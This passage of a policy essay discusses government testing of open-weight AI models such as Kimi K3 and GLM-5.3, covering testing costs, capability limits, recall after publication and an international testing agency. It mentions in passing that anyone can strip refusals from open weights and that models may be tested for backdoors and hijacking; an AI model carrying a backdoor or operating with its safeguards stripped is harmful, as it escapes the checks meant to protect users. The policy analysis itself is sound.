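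Moonshot might well submit K3 for testing, since it earns money when Amazon sells the model. Zhipu has less reason to submit a model that it gives away under the MIT licence. Amazon could submit that model instead, or the government could test it without asking anyone. CAISI has downloaded Zhipu's weights to test them, and UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its weights were public. Testers need less cooperation from the developer of an open model, because the developer of a closed one can refuse access.

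Speed and money are more serious obstacles to government testing than permission is. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author saw this while working at the State Department. The Commerce Department's leaders then left the results unpublished for months. The paper estimates that a strong testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year. A provider would pay about the same to rent 1,400 B300s for a year at $5 an hour each.

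The choice of what to measure matters more. Suppose regulators banned any model that helped with cyberattacks beyond a certain level. Fable could pass because Anthropic's filters block most dangerous requests. An open model with the same ability would fail because anyone can remove its refusals. Even a neutral test would therefore set a lower limit on ability for open models. Open models do pose more risk at the same ability, but if regulators set the limit too low, they would protect closed developers, as Sacks fears.

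Amodei would exempt less capable models and use the tests to determine how risky open weights are. He also mentions research on "modular training strategies" that might make open models safer. If these methods work, the limit for open models could rise.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes testing models for "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", as well as for backdoors and susceptibility to hijacking. It says that on the evidence so far, no Chinese model would come close to passing. It is fair to warn customers about political slant, but slant isn't a dangerous capability, and excluding models for their political answers would invite a free-speech challenge. Allies would also see a standard that every Chinese model is expected to fail as a restriction by nationality, which the paper says testing should help the United States avoid.

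### When a model fails after publication

*Regulate, Don't Ban* says the government could withdraw a model from the market if later tests found a flaw. This works for a closed model because the developer can switch it off. Withdrawing an open model means telling Amazon and other hosts to stop selling it, but everyone who already has the file keeps it.

GLM-5.3 shows how little a ban based on capability might achieve once a model's weights are public. Suppose regulators had decided in October that any model able to turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks was too dangerous to sell. Hosts would have dropped GLM-5.3 and law-abiding companies would have stopped using it, but a criminal with the weights could have carried on. This is Amodei's objection to a ban. The model's test result would have been more useful as a warning to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, to shorten the time between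 publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

A flaw found after a model is published is a better reason to restrict its use when the flaw harms the user. If testers found that a model wrote insecure code for hospitals, removing it from Bedrock would protect the hospitals that rely on Bedrock. The government could restrict that version and allow the next if the developer fixed the problem, without deciding whether the developer was a bad actor.

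Models need to be tested for misuse before their weights are published. The American government could require this of American developers but has no practical way to make Moonshot wait. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and he thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons. *Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests an international testing agency whose results all governments would accept. The agency would need early access to the weights, and each government would have to promise to delay publication if a model failed. China's draft export rules grant an automatic licence for publishing, so they would not provide for such a delay.

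The administration asks for much less in its voluntary August framework, which provides for reviews of closed models but not published ones. According to Axios, the administration doesn't plan to publish the framework. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". An unnamed source familiar with the discussions said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration is more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

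Officials can't recall a model once its weights are published, so leaving those models alone is defensible. A review that covers only closed models is harder to defend. If a problem appears after release, Anthropic can add a filter to Fable or withdraw it, as it had to in June. A developer that publishes its weights has to find the problem before release, so an early review would help it more than it would help Anthropic.
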